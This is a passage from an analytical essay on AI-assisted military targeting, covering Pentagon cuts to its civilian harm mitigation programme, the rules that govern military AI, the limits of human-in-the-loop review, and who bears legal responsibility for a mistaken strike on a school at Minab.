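On the illustrative figures used earlier, a second reviewer with separate evidence could catch several times as many errors as one who rereads the record. The Pentagon set up a programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, that could supply such reviewers. It published its plan for the programme in August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, and a department-wide policy followed in December 2023, as Myers (2023) reported in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. Staff in the regional commands studied daily life in places where American forces might strike, and some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed attacks.

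Hegseth then dismantled most of the civilian protection programme, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). In early 2025 he asked the military's top commanders whether to cut 65 percent of its staff, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish it. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its staff and warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" without them, but the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant.

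By the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had one person left, although it had said it needed at least nine. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take one specialist almost 17 ten-hour days, or 16 specialists about ten hours each.

None of this proves that the cuts caused the Minab strike, since a specialist might have missed the school too. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that total doesn't measure the effect of the cuts either, because the amount of fighting varies from year to year. Central Command's warning is better evidence, because its officers gave it before the war and would bear the consequences of being wrong.

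Part of the programme may return under a plan that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed in April 2026, with a staff of 70. If Central Command got the same share as before, it would have about six people, still short of its own minimum. Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reported in the war's fifth month that the plan awaited Hegseth's signature and that a Pentagon inspector general had found that the cuts may have broken the law. In September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO headquarters meeting of a group on protecting civilians that it had co-founded, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* reported (Allam and Rose, 2026).

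*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up its civilian-harm work. An assistant could help a small staff get through more cases. But if it draws on the same intelligence as the targeting software, it would not be an independent check on that intelligence.

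### Rules written for military AI

The best-known American rule on military AI largely leaves out software that recommends targets. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A Tomahawk flying to coordinates chosen by an officer easily counts as semi-autonomous, however the officer chose them, and the directive doesn't address whether the officer had good reason to believe the information on the screen.

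Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the Iran war has shown AI advising on steps before anyone fires a weapon, and that it is unclear how the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. One could reply that the directive is about weapons and that targeting doctrine already governs planning. Extending the directive to every program that sorts intelligence could also delay useful tools with reviews. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, and require a tested error rate for that task.

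In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which made the deadline 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, but it also orders standard testing methods and a training course on AI's capabilities and limits, both of which could help with decision-support software.

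The targeting doctrine of April 2026, as quoted by NDTV, warns the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The doctrine also suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate them, but this is useful only if the platforms collected their data independently.

International rules are broader but weaker. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. Its call for training to reduce automation bias isn't legally binding, and a state can comply by holding a lecture without measuring whether it changes behaviour. NATO adopted principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, and bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Traceability would help prevent double counting if it let users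 trace each report back to its collector, but the principle doesn't specify this.

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and a group of government experts has met on the subject since 2016. The UN set 2026 as the target date for a binding treaty. Just Security wrote in July that states had not met the main goals of the talks, partly because they disagree about definitions. A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not cover Maven as long as a person approves each strike.

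In the United States, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its annual defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define those levels, so a command whose officers spent 72 seconds on each target could claim to comply.

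The clause will become law only if it survives negotiations with the House, which were under way according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Some Democrats have pressed for tighter limits. Their party won both chambers in November and takes control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

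Pentagon officials answer most concerns about AI targeting by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. One told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 keeps this in place. The directive sets a looser standard, requiring weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human input. The April doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

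Even where the assurance that a human is in the loop is accurate, it guarantees little, since people approved the strikes at Kabul and Minab and the missile that hit the Tornado. Crootof says that putting a human in the loop "is not a solution", because combining people and machines creates problems of its own. The evidence against human review is somewhat one-sided, since a target that an officer rejects never becomes a scandal. Officials did stop the operation against the Chinese ship. A person can also refuse a plainly wrong order and be held responsible in court, which software can't. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

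A law requiring a human in the loop would do more if it also required a minimum time for each review, evidence from outside the system and the authority to reject a target. Commands could test compliance by logging what each reviewer opened, for how long, and how many targets they rejected. They could then identify an officer whose review was only nominal, such as one who had approved 1,000 targets in a row without opening a folder. Bo notes that tools for recording decisions this way already exist.

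### Responsibility for a good-faith mistake

The doctrine of April 2026 holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tool they use, so they cannot blame the tool for a violation. The rule is harder to apply to a commander who honestly relied on a wrong output and could not have known it was wrong.

Whether the attack was unlawful is disputed. Just Security explains that international law sets an objective test, under which an attack on a school is unlawful even if the attacker thought it was a base. The United States does not consider such a mistake unlawful if the belief was reasonable and in good faith. Suppose the display gives the warehouse a 98.5 percent chance of being military because it has counted one informant three times. Under the American standard, relying on the display was probably reasonable if the commander could not have discovered this, but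 probably not if one click would have shown it and there were hours to spare.

A good-faith test can favor commanders who know less, because they can more easily excuse an error if their headquarters never showed them doubts about the intelligence. The duty to verify is meant to prevent this. A commentary on the 2023 manual in Articles of War, also titled *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, stresses that targeting decisions must be consistent with that duty as well as made in good faith.

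Criminal liability is harder to establish. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so a mistake based on stale data falls well short of a war crime. The United States is not a party to the statute. Human Rights Watch says recklessness is enough, and Bo argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of recklessness or even intent. The disagreement matters most for an official who ignored specific warnings.

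According to Just Security, a more realistic route to prosecution is Article 92 of the American military code, which punishes dereliction of duty. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and at least negligently failed to perform it, but not that the person wished to harm civilians. The article applies only to uniformed personnel, which would exclude civilian analysts and Palantir's staff. Prosecutors also need to identify a specific person's failure. At Minab, one analyst put a note in the wrong tool, several reviewers did not change the label, and planners were rushed. Each could truthfully say that someone else should have caught the error.

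The company is also hard to hold liable. Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified against product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. She also argues that victims have no remedy under international or domestic law if nobody acted wilfully and the state committed no wrongful act. Human Rights Watch holds that the United States does owe reparations for the Minab strike, because failing to take feasible precautions is a violation regardless of intent.

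Crootof proposes a system that would compensate civilians for accidents in war without proof of a crime. Critics could fairly object that a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense. But paying for each wrongful strike would require someone to establish that it was wrongful, which assessors now seldom do. It would also place the cost on the institution that sets the staffing, pace and software configuration, which the officer who approves the target largely does not control.
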